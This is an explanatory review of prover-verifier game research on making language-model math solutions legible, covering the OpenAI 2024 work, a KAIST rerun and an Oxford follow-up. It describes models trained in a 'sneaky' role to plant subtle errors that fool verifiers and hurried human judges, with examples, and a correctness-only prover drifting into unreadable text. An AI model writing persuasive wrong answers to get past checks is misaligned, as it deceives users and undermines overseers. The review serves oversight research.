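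They caution that poor settings may explain the failures of both the smallest and largest verifiers. They tuned the mixture of solutions from earlier rounds only at one thousandth, and a very small verifier might need more examples of ordinary mistakes, or a very large one more of the latest deceptions. They still suspect that the failures have real causes. Iterative goodharting gives some support for this in the case of the largest verifier, which again benefited less than medium-sized ones, but neither experiment used settings chosen specifically for that verifier.

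## How the helpful and sneaky solutions changed

A verifier that is harder to fool should change what the prover writes. Kirchner and colleagues trained a correctness-only baseline to see what the prover would write without a verifier.

### Training for the right answer alone

The baseline prover had no roles, and its reward depended only on whether the grader marked the final answer correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained it with PPO for 8,000 steps, with the same small KL penalty as their other runs.

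The prover became very accurate on grade-school problems, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible and people had more trouble judging them, although the final answers were still correct.

Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why the prover started to repeat its work, but the reward suggests a reason. Suppose one method gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the prover tries three methods whose mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right with probability

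$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

A prover that goes with the majority would therefore be right about 78% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller because real mistakes are seldom independent. Misreading the problem, for example, makes every method give a wrong answer. But any gain in accuracy earns more reward, and the reward doesn't penalize extra text or favour readable text. Only the KL penalty keeps the prover close to the human-like writing it started with, and that penalty was small.

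Accuracy eventually dropped sharply, at 8,000 steps, because solutions were reaching the maximum length. A solution cut off there probably never reaches its answer line, so the grader has nothing to mark. Kim and Lee dealt with this problem in their own solver, which they also trained only for correct answers. When a solution reached 2,048 tokens, they added a short cue for the answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.

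Kim and Lee's solver suggests that this kind of training doesn't always ruin the writing. After training, its solution to the library problem still has three numbered steps, including the addition of 42 and 126, and is easy to follow. This is only one sample, though. Kim and Lee also started from a chat model and trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the solver's style could change.

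### The helpful prover's accuracy

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and its solutions stayed coherent. Kirchner and colleagues take this as a sign that the prover was using the verifier's feedback to get better at solving problems.

Part of the improvement may have come from the length of the rounds. Later rounds of the main run lasted longer, which gave the helpful prover more steps in which to learn from the known answers. Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference in runs with rounds of fixed length, so longer rounds are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. However, this comparison doesn't show how much of it came from better verifiers.

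Within a round, the helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose and then fell near the end. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the fall came from the two roles sharing weights, since learning to write wrong answers in the sneaky role may have made the model more likely to write them in the helpful role. Kim and Lee saw a similar decline when they reran the method with different models, so it isn't limited to the GPT-4 family.

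SRC's flat penalty could also contribute, since it doesn't protect correct solutions that the verifier scores too low. Training a prover only in the helpful role, against the same verifier, would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy still fell late in the round, shared weights couldn't be the whole cause.

### One problem at three points in training

OpenAI's announcement shows how the helpful prover's writing changed on a problem about the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, and the father is 5 × 9 = 45. All three published solutions reach the correct answer.

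In about 20 words, the starting model wrote that "it follows" that Shawna is $3^2 = 9$ years old, and that her father is therefore $9 \cdot 5 = 45$. It never mentioned Aliya. Squaring is also an odd way to write "three times as old", and it works only because Aliya is 3. If she were 4, squaring her age would make Shawna 16 instead of 12. A reader has to go back to the problem to see why the step is valid.

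The solution from round 1 is about 90 words long. It states Aliya's age, repeats that Shawna is three times as old, and multiplies 3 by 3. Then it repeats that the father is five times as old as Shawna and multiplies 5 by 9. Each calculation comes right after the fact that justifies it, so a reader can check the steps one at a time.

By round 5 the solution had shrunk to about 70 words. It has the same steps in the same order, but it has fewer filler phrases such as "from the problem description", and it ends with a sentence that gives the father's age. The solution changed much less between rounds 1 and 5 than between the starting model and round 1.

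Some of that first difference may come from the prompts. The starting model normally worked from two solved examples, whereas the helpful prompt asks for an explanation of every step. If the prompts also differed in this way for the published solutions, the helpful prover would probably have written more even without training. Giving the helpful prompt to the starting model would show how much of the new style came from the instructions.

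The prover's earlier finetuning on human-written mathematics may also have made its solutions readable. When Kirchner and colleagues repeated checkability training without this finetuning, the training curves had the same general shape.

This check provides less evidence about the writing itself, because Kirchner and colleagues report no human judgments of the solutions from that run. The finetuning text also came from the same general pool as the pretraining data, so even the models without this stage had probably been trained on plenty of human mathematics.

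The baseline prover, which was rewarded only for correctness, had the same readable starting point and the same KL penalty, but its solutions still became unintelligible. A readable starting point was therefore not enough to keep solutions readable under that reward.

### How much accuracy the helpful prover gave up

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the correctness-only baseline, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI's announcement, checkability training achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee report the same result as 60% accuracy for checkability training and 80% for the baseline.

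Neither statement can be checked exactly. The plot of this trade-off in the 2024 paper has an accuracy axis marked from 0.3 to 0.9, but no values beside its points. It is possible to check whether the two statements agree with each other, however. If the starting model's accuracy was $a_0$, the share of the improvement that the helpful prover kept is

$$\frac{0.6 - a_0}{0.8 - a_0}.$$

This equals one half when $a_0$ is 0.4, which is within the range of the plot. But the result is sensitive to the starting accuracy, and the helpful prover would have kept 60% of the improvement if $a_0$ were 0.3 and only a third if it were 0.5. "Half" and "60% against 80%" are best treated as approximations that are consistent with each other.

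A tax of 20 percentage points is large. Out of 100 problems, the helpful prover would get about 40 wrong, compared with about 20 for the baseline.

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic. Pressure to write clearly may limit the prover's reasoning, and using a separate model to write the explanation might avoid this. They could also have narrowed the gap by stopping the baseline's training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

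The helpful prover also had less training in solving problems correctly than the baseline, which spent every step on it. In checkability training, about half of the problems went to the sneaky role. For the main human study, Kirchner and colleagues took the helpful prover's solutions from the last checkpoint of each round, after its accuracy had begun to fall. If they measured the legibility tax at the same point, it includes accuracy lost from sharing a model with a sneaky prover as well as from writing clearly.

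However, the baseline's solutions were hitting the length limit by the end of its run. With a higher limit, the baseline might have become even more accurate, which would make the tax larger.

### From bad arithmetic to misread problems

The sneaky prover's solutions to the problem about Shawna's father contain two kinds of error. In round 1, the prover begins with the same sentences as the helpful one and correctly works out that Shawna is 9. It also sets up the right final calculation, 5 times 9, but gives the result as 36. A reader can find this error just by checking the multiplication.

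In round 3 the sneaky prover's arithmetic is correct, but it uses a wrong number. The solution says that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, then calculates Shawna's age as $3 \times 5 = 15$, using the number that belongs to the father. From there it works out $5 \times 15 = 75$. To find the error, the reader has to compare the first calculation with the sentence before it and notice that the 5 should be a 3.

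One would expect this kind of shift if each new verifier blocks the previous round's tricks. A small verifier could plausibly learn to catch multiplication errors before errors in how people's ages relate.

Kirchner and colleagues also describe a shift from solutions with several obvious mistakes to solutions with subtle flaws. But the progression is less orderly in four more examples in their appendix, all of which the verifier scored highly.

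| When | Problem | Right answer | Sneaky prover's answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in round 0 | John spends 45 minutes on one exam and twice as long on the next. How long is the third if all three take 3 hours? | 45 minutes | 33 minutes | The method is right, but 45 + 90 becomes 110, 3 × 60 becomes 150, and 150 − 110 becomes 33 |
| Early in round 1 | Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. How many are left? | 48 | Unclear | The solution discusses the meaning of "lemonade" and whether relatives pressured Alex |
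| Late in round 3 | Two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. What does each pay? | $75 | $100 | 1,150 ÷ 400 becomes 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three |
| Late in round 3 | Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28. How many trees does he need at 75 logs each? | 8 | 17 | November has 11 days, 28 − 11 becomes 14, and 70 ÷ 75 becomes 16.67 |

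The flaw in the painting solution is subtle. Its only mistake is in a division that few people would do in their heads, and the wrong result, 3.25, looks plausible. The painters can't buy part of a gallon, so this small error makes them buy a whole extra gallon.

The firewood solution comes from the same stage of training, but its flaws are much cruder. It lists November as having 11 days, leaves out December and January, and gets two simple calculations wrong. The verifier still gave it a high score. Subtle flaws may have become more common by round 3, but solutions with crude ones could still score highly.

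### Where the errors sit

A few chosen examples can't establish a trend, so Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the validity of small portions of many solutions from the starting model and from different rounds of training. For each solution, they recorded the average and lowest scores across its portions.

For the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions, the average score rose over the rounds while the lowest score stayed very low. This means GPT-4 could still find a clearly flawed portion in a typical solution, but more of the text around it was sound.

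Invented scores for two of the solutions above show how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4 gives each sound step 0.9 and each flawed step 0.1. The exam solution has two sound steps and three wrong calculations, so its average is 0.42. The painting solution has three sound steps and one wrong one, so its average is 0.7. The lowest score in both solutions is 0.1.

An incorrect solution must contain at least one invalid step, so the lowest score was bound to stay low as long as GPT-4 could recognise the errors. GPT-4 was far more capable than the small verifier, so a flaw it could detect might still get past the verifier or a person in a hurry. When people judged sneaky solutions under a time limit, their accuracy fell over the rounds.

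The rising average is harder to interpret, because adding harmless text to a solution can also raise its average. If four portions that only repeated facts from the problem were added to the painting solution, and each scored 0.9, the average would rise from 0.7 to 0.8 with the mistake unchanged. The sneaky prompt includes an instruction to give as much detail as possible, so padding is a realistic possibility. Counting the flawed portions in each solution would show more directly whether there were fewer errors.

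The average also depends on how the grader treats steps that follow from an earlier mistake. In the round 3 solution about Shawna's father, multiplying 15 by 5 is valid if Shawna is 15, but she isn't. A grader that judges each step assuming the earlier ones are correct will find one flaw, while a grader that checks each number against the problem will find two.

### Using sneaky solutions to train critics

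Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could help train critic models, which point out mistakes in another model's work. A critic has to be trained on flawed work, and ordinary mistakes may be too easy to spot or too rare in a strong model's output. A sneaky prover can produce as many flawed solutions as the developers want, and it has been trained to make the flaws hard for a verifier to notice.

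Solutions with one isolated error are the most useful for this purpose. A critic trained on the lemonade solution could learn to object to rambling, which wouldn't help it with the painting solution. To criticise the painting solution correctly, it has to find the faulty division without objecting to the other steps.

However, the known answers show only that a solution is wrong, and a critic also has to learn where the error is. For some problems, developers could find the error by comparing the sneaky solution with a helpful one. The two round 1 solutions about Shawna's father agree until the last multiplication, so the flaw is where the numbers first differ. When the two solutions use different methods, someone would have to find the error by hand or ask a stronger model. Kirchner and colleagues propose training critics on sneaky solutions but did not test it, so it is unknown whether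 practice on deliberate flaws would also make a critic better at catching a model's unintended mistakes.

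## Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to satisfy a small model, so they had to test separately whether people could check its solutions. They ran two studies with paid contractors: a pilot with 10 judges, then a larger and better-designed study with 75. The larger study covers the starting model, the correctness-only baseline and the helpful prover. All the results about people judging sneaky solutions come from the pilot.

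### How the main study worked

For each problem in the GSM8K test set, the researchers sampled 128 solutions and kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover. The provers were the starting model, the baseline after 3,000 and after 7,000 steps, and the helpful prover at the end of each round of the main run.

The researchers excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. These were mainly problems that a prover almost always or almost never got right. A prover that solves a problem 95% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance of getting all 128 samples right, while one that solves it 99.5% of the time has about a 53% chance.

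The researchers assigned solutions to judges at random, but made sure each judge saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each prover. Judges had 45 seconds to read a problem and its solution and choose "True" or "False". They couldn't use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. The researchers told them to be lenient about language, focus on the mathematics, and guess if time was running out. Their pay depended on completing the tasks, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

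Each judge worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The study collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per judge. The researchers excluded four judges whose results were statistically no better than chance. If the other 71 averaged 80% accuracy, including four people at 50% would have lowered the average to 78.4%. Every judge saw solutions from every prover, so excluding the four can't explain much of the difference between provers.

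The time limit was tight for one published task. The problem gives the relative weights of a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird in a container that weighs 20 pounds, and the solution correctly finds a total of 260 pounds. The problem and solution contain nearly 240 words, not counting the calculations, so a judge who wanted to read everything had to read about five words a second while also checking the sums. The solution also states that the frog "is a green toad", when it means that they weigh the same.

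### Judging the correctness-only baseline

Judges could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the baseline's solutions, making nearly twice as many errors according to OpenAI's announcement.

The paper plots human accuracy on an axis marked from 0.65 to 0.85 but gives no exact values. If both accuracies lie within that range and errors nearly doubled, judges must have been right about 80–85% of the time on the starting model's solutions and about 65–73% on the baseline's. Guessing would give 50%, so the judges lost a large part of their advantage over chance.

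Some of this loss may be due to the solutions' length. The baseline had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and a judge with 45 seconds may not have reached the end. With ten minutes, the judge might have checked one method and ignored the rest. But Kirchner and colleagues describe the late solutions as largely unintelligible, so more time might not have been enough.

The scoring may also have counted some reasonable judgements as errors. The researchers asked judges to assess the whole solution, while the automatic grader checks only the final answer. If the grader supplied the labels, as the sampling procedure suggests, a judge who rejected a nonsensical solution that ended in the right number would have been marked wrong, even though the text gave no good reason to believe the answer.

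The problems may also have differed between provers. A more accurate prover gets more problems right on all 128 attempts. If the researchers excluded these problems for each prover separately, the baseline's remaining problems were probably harder on average than the starting model's. Comparing the provers only on problems where each supplied both a correct and an incorrect solution would remove this difference.

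The drop in accuracy was largest on problems the prover couldn't reliably solve, which are also the problems where checking matters most. If a prover is right 98% of the time on some problem, a reader who accepts every solution will be wrong only 2% of the time, but if it is right half the time, the reader has to rely on the written steps.

The slowdown may be larger than the published times suggest, because the averages include only correct judgements. They exclude cases where a judge struggled with a solution for the full 45 seconds and then guessed wrong.

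### Judging the helpful prover

Judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

Judges must therefore have found the early rounds' solutions harder to check than the starting model's. OpenAI's statement that the training made text easier for people to evaluate is true compared with earlier rounds and the baseline, but measured legibility was the same as the starting model's. That is still a good result, because the baseline became less legible as it gained accuracy, while the helpful prover gained accuracy with no measured loss of legibility.

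The improvement over the rounds is the best evidence that the verifier was responsible. Every round began with the same prover weights, so accumulated training doesn't explain why later provers were more legible. The prompt doesn't explain it either, since it asked for a detailed explanation in every round. Later rounds did last longer, but longer training had made the baseline's solutions worse. The remaining explanation is the verifier, which by the later rounds had trained on a wider range of deceptive solutions. Excluding problems that the prover always solved probably worked against the trend, since it would have left later provers with harder problems.

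There were enough judgements to detect a substantial change. If they were spread evenly over, say, nine sets of solutions, each set would have about 1,800. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because the same people and problems recur. A ten-point gap between the starting model and the baseline would be far larger than that, but a difference of a point or two between neighbouring rounds could be chance.

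Having many judges doesn't make up for having only one training run. All the helpful solutions came from a single series of provers, trained against verifiers one thousandth of the provers' size. Another run might have produced solutions in a somewhat different style.

Kirchner and colleagues also report overall accuracy without separating how often people rejected correct solutions from how often they accepted incorrect ones. A prover trained to be convincing might also make its honest mistakes more convincing. The invented figures below show how overall accuracy could rise whether or not this happens. The last column is based on another invented figure, that the prover is right 60% of the time.

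| Invented case | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | Accuracy on a balanced set | Accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | 70% | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| Later round, judges catch more mistakes | 78% | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Later round, judges accept more of everything | 92% | 72% | 82% | 83% |

The judges are seven points more accurate in both later rounds than in the early one. But in the last row they miss more mistakes, and a solution they accept is slightly less likely to be correct. The SRC reward penalizes the helpful prover for convincing mistakes, which gives some reason to expect the better case. Separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions would show which case is closer to the truth.

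### The pilot and the sneaky solutions

In the pilot, 10 judges had one minute per solution. They judged the solutions from round 0 first, then those from round 1, and so on, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

Three findings depend on the pilot. Judges became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. Their accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds of iterative goodharting, the training that rewards only the verifier's score. The human judgements of solutions trained against a verifier as large as the prover also came from the pilot, so the claim that those solutions were hard to read is less secure than the main study's results.

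Every judge saw the rounds in the same order, so a change in the judges would look the same as a change in the solutions. Practice and tiredness would distort the results in opposite directions.

| Result in the pilot | If judges improved with practice | If judges grew tired or careless |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fell on sneaky solutions | The solutions became even harder to judge than the fall suggests | Some or all of the fall may have come from the judges |
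| No significant change with iterative goodharting | Practice may have hidden solutions becoming harder to judge | Fatigue may have hidden solutions becoming easier to judge |

Suppose the judges' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from 80% to 74%. If practice had raised accuracy by four points by the last round, harder solutions would have lowered it by ten. If fatigue had lowered accuracy by six points, the solutions wouldn't have become any harder. Showing the rounds in random order would have spread both effects evenly across the rounds. The main study assigned its solutions at random, but it didn't include the sneaky prover.

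Other evidence also suggests that the sneaky solutions became harder to judge. When GPT-4 graded them piece by piece, it rated more of the text around the flaws as sound in later rounds. Readers in a hurry would plausibly miss an isolated flaw more often than one among several. The direction of the pilot's result is therefore believable, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Kirchner and colleagues note that judges still correctly labelled a comparatively high share of sneaky solutions. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong by the end of a round. Unless the researchers balanced the pilot's samples as they did in the main study, a judge could have done well by rejecting nearly everything.

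The goodharting result is even harder to interpret. With ten judges, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also used a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size, although iterative goodharting had helped more with verifiers three thousandths and one hundredth of the prover's size. The result gives no reason to think that the method makes solutions more legible, but it doesn't rule that out.

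### From small verifiers to people

Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that legibility carried over from small models to people. Solutions that were easier for the verifier to check were also easier for people to check, and deceptions that were harder for the verifier to detect were also harder for people to detect. Nothing in the training required this, since the verifier was never given human judgements of clarity.

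Earlier work also gave some reason to doubt that extra explanation always helps people who are short of time. Kirchner and colleagues cite *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which arguments written by people did not make time-limited judges more accurate.

"Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs" describes training against small verifiers as a plausible way to make outputs more legible and a promising candidate for scalable oversight. It also says that legibility to humans is what ultimately matters, and calls for more extensive human studies. OpenAI's announcement goes further and presents reduced reliance on human judgements of legibility as a significant advantage for aligning superintelligent systems.

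In the main study, training one series of provers against a small verifier produced solutions to grade-school math problems that people could judge quickly, while training for correctness alone didn't. The solutions became easier for people to check even though dedicated attackers could fool most of the verifiers, so a verifier apparently doesn't need to be very robust to make a prover's solutions more readable.

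The study can't show how the size gap between prover and verifier affects how legible solutions are to people, although being able to vary this gap was one reason for using small models. In the main study, people judged only solutions from provers trained against one size of verifier. They didn't judge solutions from provers trained against verifiers one hundredth the prover's size, which resisted attack much better.

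A hurried contractor's task is also very different from supervising a system more capable than oneself. A reviewer facing an advanced proof may have plenty of time and still be unable to tell whether a step holds. Clear writing would help that reviewer find the step, but it wouldn't supply the knowledge needed to judge it. Experts might gain less from clear writing, because they can repair a badly explained argument themselves.

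The worry about persuasive errors is more serious. Kirchner and colleagues write that outputs are legible to humans if people accept them as correct and can't be fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. The main study tested whether people accept correct solutions, but only partly tested whether they can be fooled, because the helpful prover's incorrect solutions were unintentional mistakes. Only the pilot tested deliberate deception, and people did worse as training went on, while the verifier became harder to fool over the same rounds.

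One likely reason is that the verifier, unlike the people, trained on each round's deceptions. The contractors in the main study received no feedback, and the pilot was meant to measure judges, not teach them. People who studied earlier sneaky solutions might learn to spot later ones, but nobody has tried this with the OpenAI provers.

Developers don't have to release the sneaky prover, and its errors are useful for training verifiers. But it shares its weights with the helpful prover, and a paragraph in the prompt is enough to switch roles, so anyone who obtained the model and the prompt could use them to write subtly wrong solutions. The sneaky prover's solutions were optimized only against a small model. A prover rewarded for deceiving people could learn to exploit weaknesses that people have and the verifier lacks, so the pilot's judges may have faced a fairly mild form of the problem.

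How the solutions are presented might also affect how well people can check them. Both the verifier and the contractors judged one solution at a time, which Kirchner and colleagues compare to "consultancy", where a judge hears from a single adviser who may be honest or deceptive. They cite *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which found that human judges did better when they saw both sides. A judge who saw a helpful and a sneaky solution side by side could go straight to the step where they differ. The judge could also be given the trained verifier's score. The contractors had neither kind of help, so their results are for unaided checking.

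## What has been reproduced and what has not

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the 2024 experiments exactly, because OpenAI didn't disclose the sizes of its models or many of its training settings. Other researchers have to choose their own, so if their results differ, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the method or the models.

Kim and Lee of KAIST appear to have published the only rerun so far, along with their code. They ran it as a baseline for their own version of the game, in which one model solves the problem and another explains the solution. Checkability training again reduced accuracy, and by more than in OpenAI's experiments. They used no human judges, so the main claim of the 2024 work, that the training helps people check solutions, still rests on OpenAI's own studies.

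### A rerun with small open models

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the verifier. They took 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, and gave half to each model. They list these changes to the method:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| RLOO instead of PPO | Unclear |
| Cross-entropy instead of the pairwise loss | Probably small, as in OpenAI's preliminary experiments |
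| Verifier scores rescaled to the same spread in every batch | Faster learning when the scores are close together |
| Correct answer included in the sneaky prompt | Easier deception |
| New prompts | Unclear |

Kim and Lee rescaled the scores to speed up training. For example, a batch of four solutions with scores of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and another with scores of 21, 20, 19 and 18 would both be rescaled to about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four nearly equal solutions therefore affect training as strongly as four very different ones. The prover gets a strong signal from every batch, but some of that signal may come from tiny, meaningless score differences.

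The new prompts describe a game against a verifier in which the sneaky prover should maximize the verifier's confidence in a wrong solution. OpenAI's sneaky prompt was instead a request for a subtle flaw as a "study aid".

Kim and Lee's list leaves out some differences. They used 8,000 problems per model, while OpenAI's experiments used more than 50,000. For reinforcement learning, they used rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a very small set of added ones.

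The verifier was also much closer to the prover in size, with about a fifth as many parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to relative pretraining compute, but if the compute ratio was similar, it falls between one sixty-third and 1, where Kirchner and colleagues reported no results for the SRC reward.

### How much accuracy survived

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 problems that they hadn't used in training.

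| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Reproduced checkability training | 22.3% |

The share of the improvement that survived checkability training is

$$\frac{22.3-9.6}{57.0-9.6} = \frac{12.7}{47.4} \approx 0.27.$$

OpenAI reported a share of about half. The legibility tax was nearly 35 percentage points in the rerun, compared with about 20 in the original.

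Random selection of test problems can't explain this difference. With 1,024 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share is roughly 20% to 33%. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Kim and Lee report only one accuracy figure for each method, so another run with the same settings might have kept noticeably more or less.

The weak starting model may account for part of the larger loss. If the helpful prover starts out right about 9.6% of the time and writes four solutions per problem, at most about a third of its batches will contain a correct one:

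$$1-(1-0.096)^4 \approx 0.33.$$

When all four solutions are wrong, a reward for correct answers alone gives each of them zero, and RLOO makes no update from that batch. An SRC-style reward still ranks the wrong solutions by their verifier scores, so RLOO updates the prover without a correct solution to learn from. These updates would add a lot of noise early in training. OpenAI's prover had already learned from mathematical text, including some GSM8K problems, so it should have had far fewer batches with no correct solutions.

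The helpful prover was also trained less on getting answers right. Kim and Lee trained their correctness-only solver on this for eight full passes through the data, while the helpful prover shared its training with the sneaky role and could stop earlier. Kim and Lee don't say when in training they measured the 22.3%. If they measured it at the end of a round, it would include the late fall in accuracy that they, like Kirchner and colleagues, saw in the helpful prover.

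Kim and Lee's prover had no private space to reason in before it wrote its solution, so the verifier scored the same text that the prover used to work out the answer. They think this could have been a main cause of the legibility tax, alongside the attempt to train one model for both correctness and checkability.

Given these differences, 27% isn't a better estimate than OpenAI's half. But the rerun adds evidence that the tax isn't limited to the GPT-4 family and that it can be much larger than in the original experiments.

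### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

The rerun ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's average score within the training limit. This fits the 2024 finding that later verifiers are harder to fool.

Kim and Lee's evidence is weaker than OpenAI's because they didn't train separate attackers against their finished verifiers or repeat the best-of-$n$ test. Their sneaky prover was also a small model with very few trainable parameters, so a stronger one might have fooled the verifiers.

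### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee's remedy for the legibility tax follows a suggestion Kirchner and colleagues made in 2024. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze its parameters. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution, which it rewrites so that the verifier can check it.

The translator must keep the solver's final answer in its faithful role and argue for an incorrect answer in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid it. As in the original game, the verifier learns to separate correct from incorrect translations, and training continues in rounds.

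They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound, under their conditional definition of completeness. The solver's mistakes complicate the proof because a faithful translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and both roles are then trying to trick the verifier.

Kim and Lee changed the reward in practice to reduce this problem. Let $v'$ be a translation's rescaled score, and let $q$ be 1 if the translation fills its role and 0 if it doesn't. Let $c_s$ be 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With the penalties they used, the reward is

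$$R_T = \begin{cases}-2 & \text{if } q=0 \text{ or } v'\le 0,\\ v' & \text{if } q=1,\ v'>0 \text{ and the role is sneaky},\\ (2c_s-1)\,v' & \text{if } q=1,\ v'>0 \text{ and the role is faithful}.\end{cases}$$

The factor $2c_s-1$ reverses the sign when the solver is wrong. If a faithful translator then writes an above-average translation, it loses more the more convincing that translation is. Suppose the translator writes four translations that all keep the solver's answer and have the rescaled scores from the earlier example.

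| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The reversal is weaker than it looks, because the unconvincing translations of a wrong solution still receive the lowest reward. RLOO compares each translation with the average of the other three. In the last column, the most convincing translation gets −1.34 while the others average −1.48, so training makes it slightly more common. Training increases the frequency of the mildly convincing one the most. On this batch, the translator therefore learns to make wrong solutions somewhat convincing, when ideally they would look as doubtful as possible. Kim and Lee don't report a comparison with and without the reversed sign.

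The faithful translator also has no label showing whether the solver is right, so it can present wrong solutions less convincingly only if it learns to detect signs of a mistake in the problem or the solver's working.

### What the translator kept and what it lost

The solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator, a difference of about one problem out of 1,024. The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so it changed only about two answers.

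This removes the legibility tax in the narrow sense that almost no accuracy is lost. But the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator only has to copy that number, so high accuracy was nearly guaranteed whatever happened to the explanation. Whether the explanations became more legible is harder to establish, and Kim and Lee say they ran no human experiments to measure it.

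They observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. On the library problem, though, the solver and the untrained translator had both written out the final addition, and after eight rounds the faithful translator skipped it despite instructions to make no logical leaps. If the verifier could do the sum itself, it would probably not have lowered the translation's score for the omission.

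The sneaky translator improved more clearly on the same problem. Before training, its solution stated halfway through that the correct answer was 168, then answered 210 and ended with a line about being sure that the verifier would be convinced. By round 8, its solution stopped at 126 and contained neither of these giveaways.

The published sample covers only one problem, and other translations may have kept their important steps. But it does not support the idea that the translator made the solver's work easier to check. The solver's solution was already clear, so the translator had little to improve. A better test would start with a solver whose solutions people struggle to follow, such as OpenAI's correctness-only baseline, and measure whether people judge the translations more accurately than the originals.

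Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the helpful prover lost accuracy late in training because the model was also learning to write wrong answers in its sneaky role. Kim and Lee's game also trains the translator in both a faithful and a sneaky role, but the faithful translator's agreement with the solver rose towards 100% and stayed there. Training in two roles is therefore not enough to cause a decline. It may cause one only when the model has to work out the answer itself.

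Separating the models may also ease Kirchner and colleagues' concern about training pressure on the chain of thought, because the verifier's score affects only the translator. Training doesn't reward the solver for sounding convincing, so its reasoning should be more useful for spotting signs of bad intent than text shaped partly by a verifier. But the solver's reasoning could still become unreadable, because its training rewards only correct answers.

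Kim and Lee's translator also has a drawback when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, because it has to keep the solver's mistake. A prover that writes its own solution may correct a mistake while spelling out the steps, and change its answer. If the translator's explanation exposes the faulty step, the reader benefits, but if it makes the fault harder to see, the reader is worse off than with the solver's rough version.

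Kim and Lee propose a simple experiment that would help explain the legibility tax. They would keep a single prover but let it reason before writing the solution that the verifier sees. If that prover came close to 57%, the lack of room to reason would explain most of the tax, and a separate translator would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 22%, the conflict between being correct and being checkable would be the more likely cause.

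### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day, at the University of Oxford, tested related games on other tasks. They object partly to the format used by Anil and colleagues and in checkability training, where the prover sends one message and the verifier gives a verdict without being able to ask about a suspicious step.

In complexity theory, a verifier that receives a single message from the prover and must never accept a false claim can handle only problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. A verifier that asks questions and accepts a small chance of error can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

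Questions help because the prover doesn't know in advance what the verifier will ask, so it can't prepare. In the graph isomorphism problem, for example, the task is to decide whether two networks of points and links have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. A prover that keeps finding good matches is probably telling the truth.

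This objection matters less for grade-school arithmetic, where a few written steps can prove the answer, than it would for tasks whose correct answers have no short written proof. Kirchner and colleagues also expected a conversation to help, and thought it could let the models learn from far fewer examples. They suggested a game in which the prover alternately argues that a claim is true and that it is false, trying each time to change the verifier's judgment.

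Hammond and Adam-Day first compared protocols on graph isomorphism, using small neural networks and 10,000 synthetic graphs of about ten points each. A verifier that could question one prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly. Three other protocols brought no improvement: the single-message game, a debate between two provers, and a game in which the verifier questioned two separate provers. They attribute this mainly to the task, which has an easy solution for a verifier that can question one prover. Verifiers that couldn't solve the problem alone gained the most from questioning a prover.

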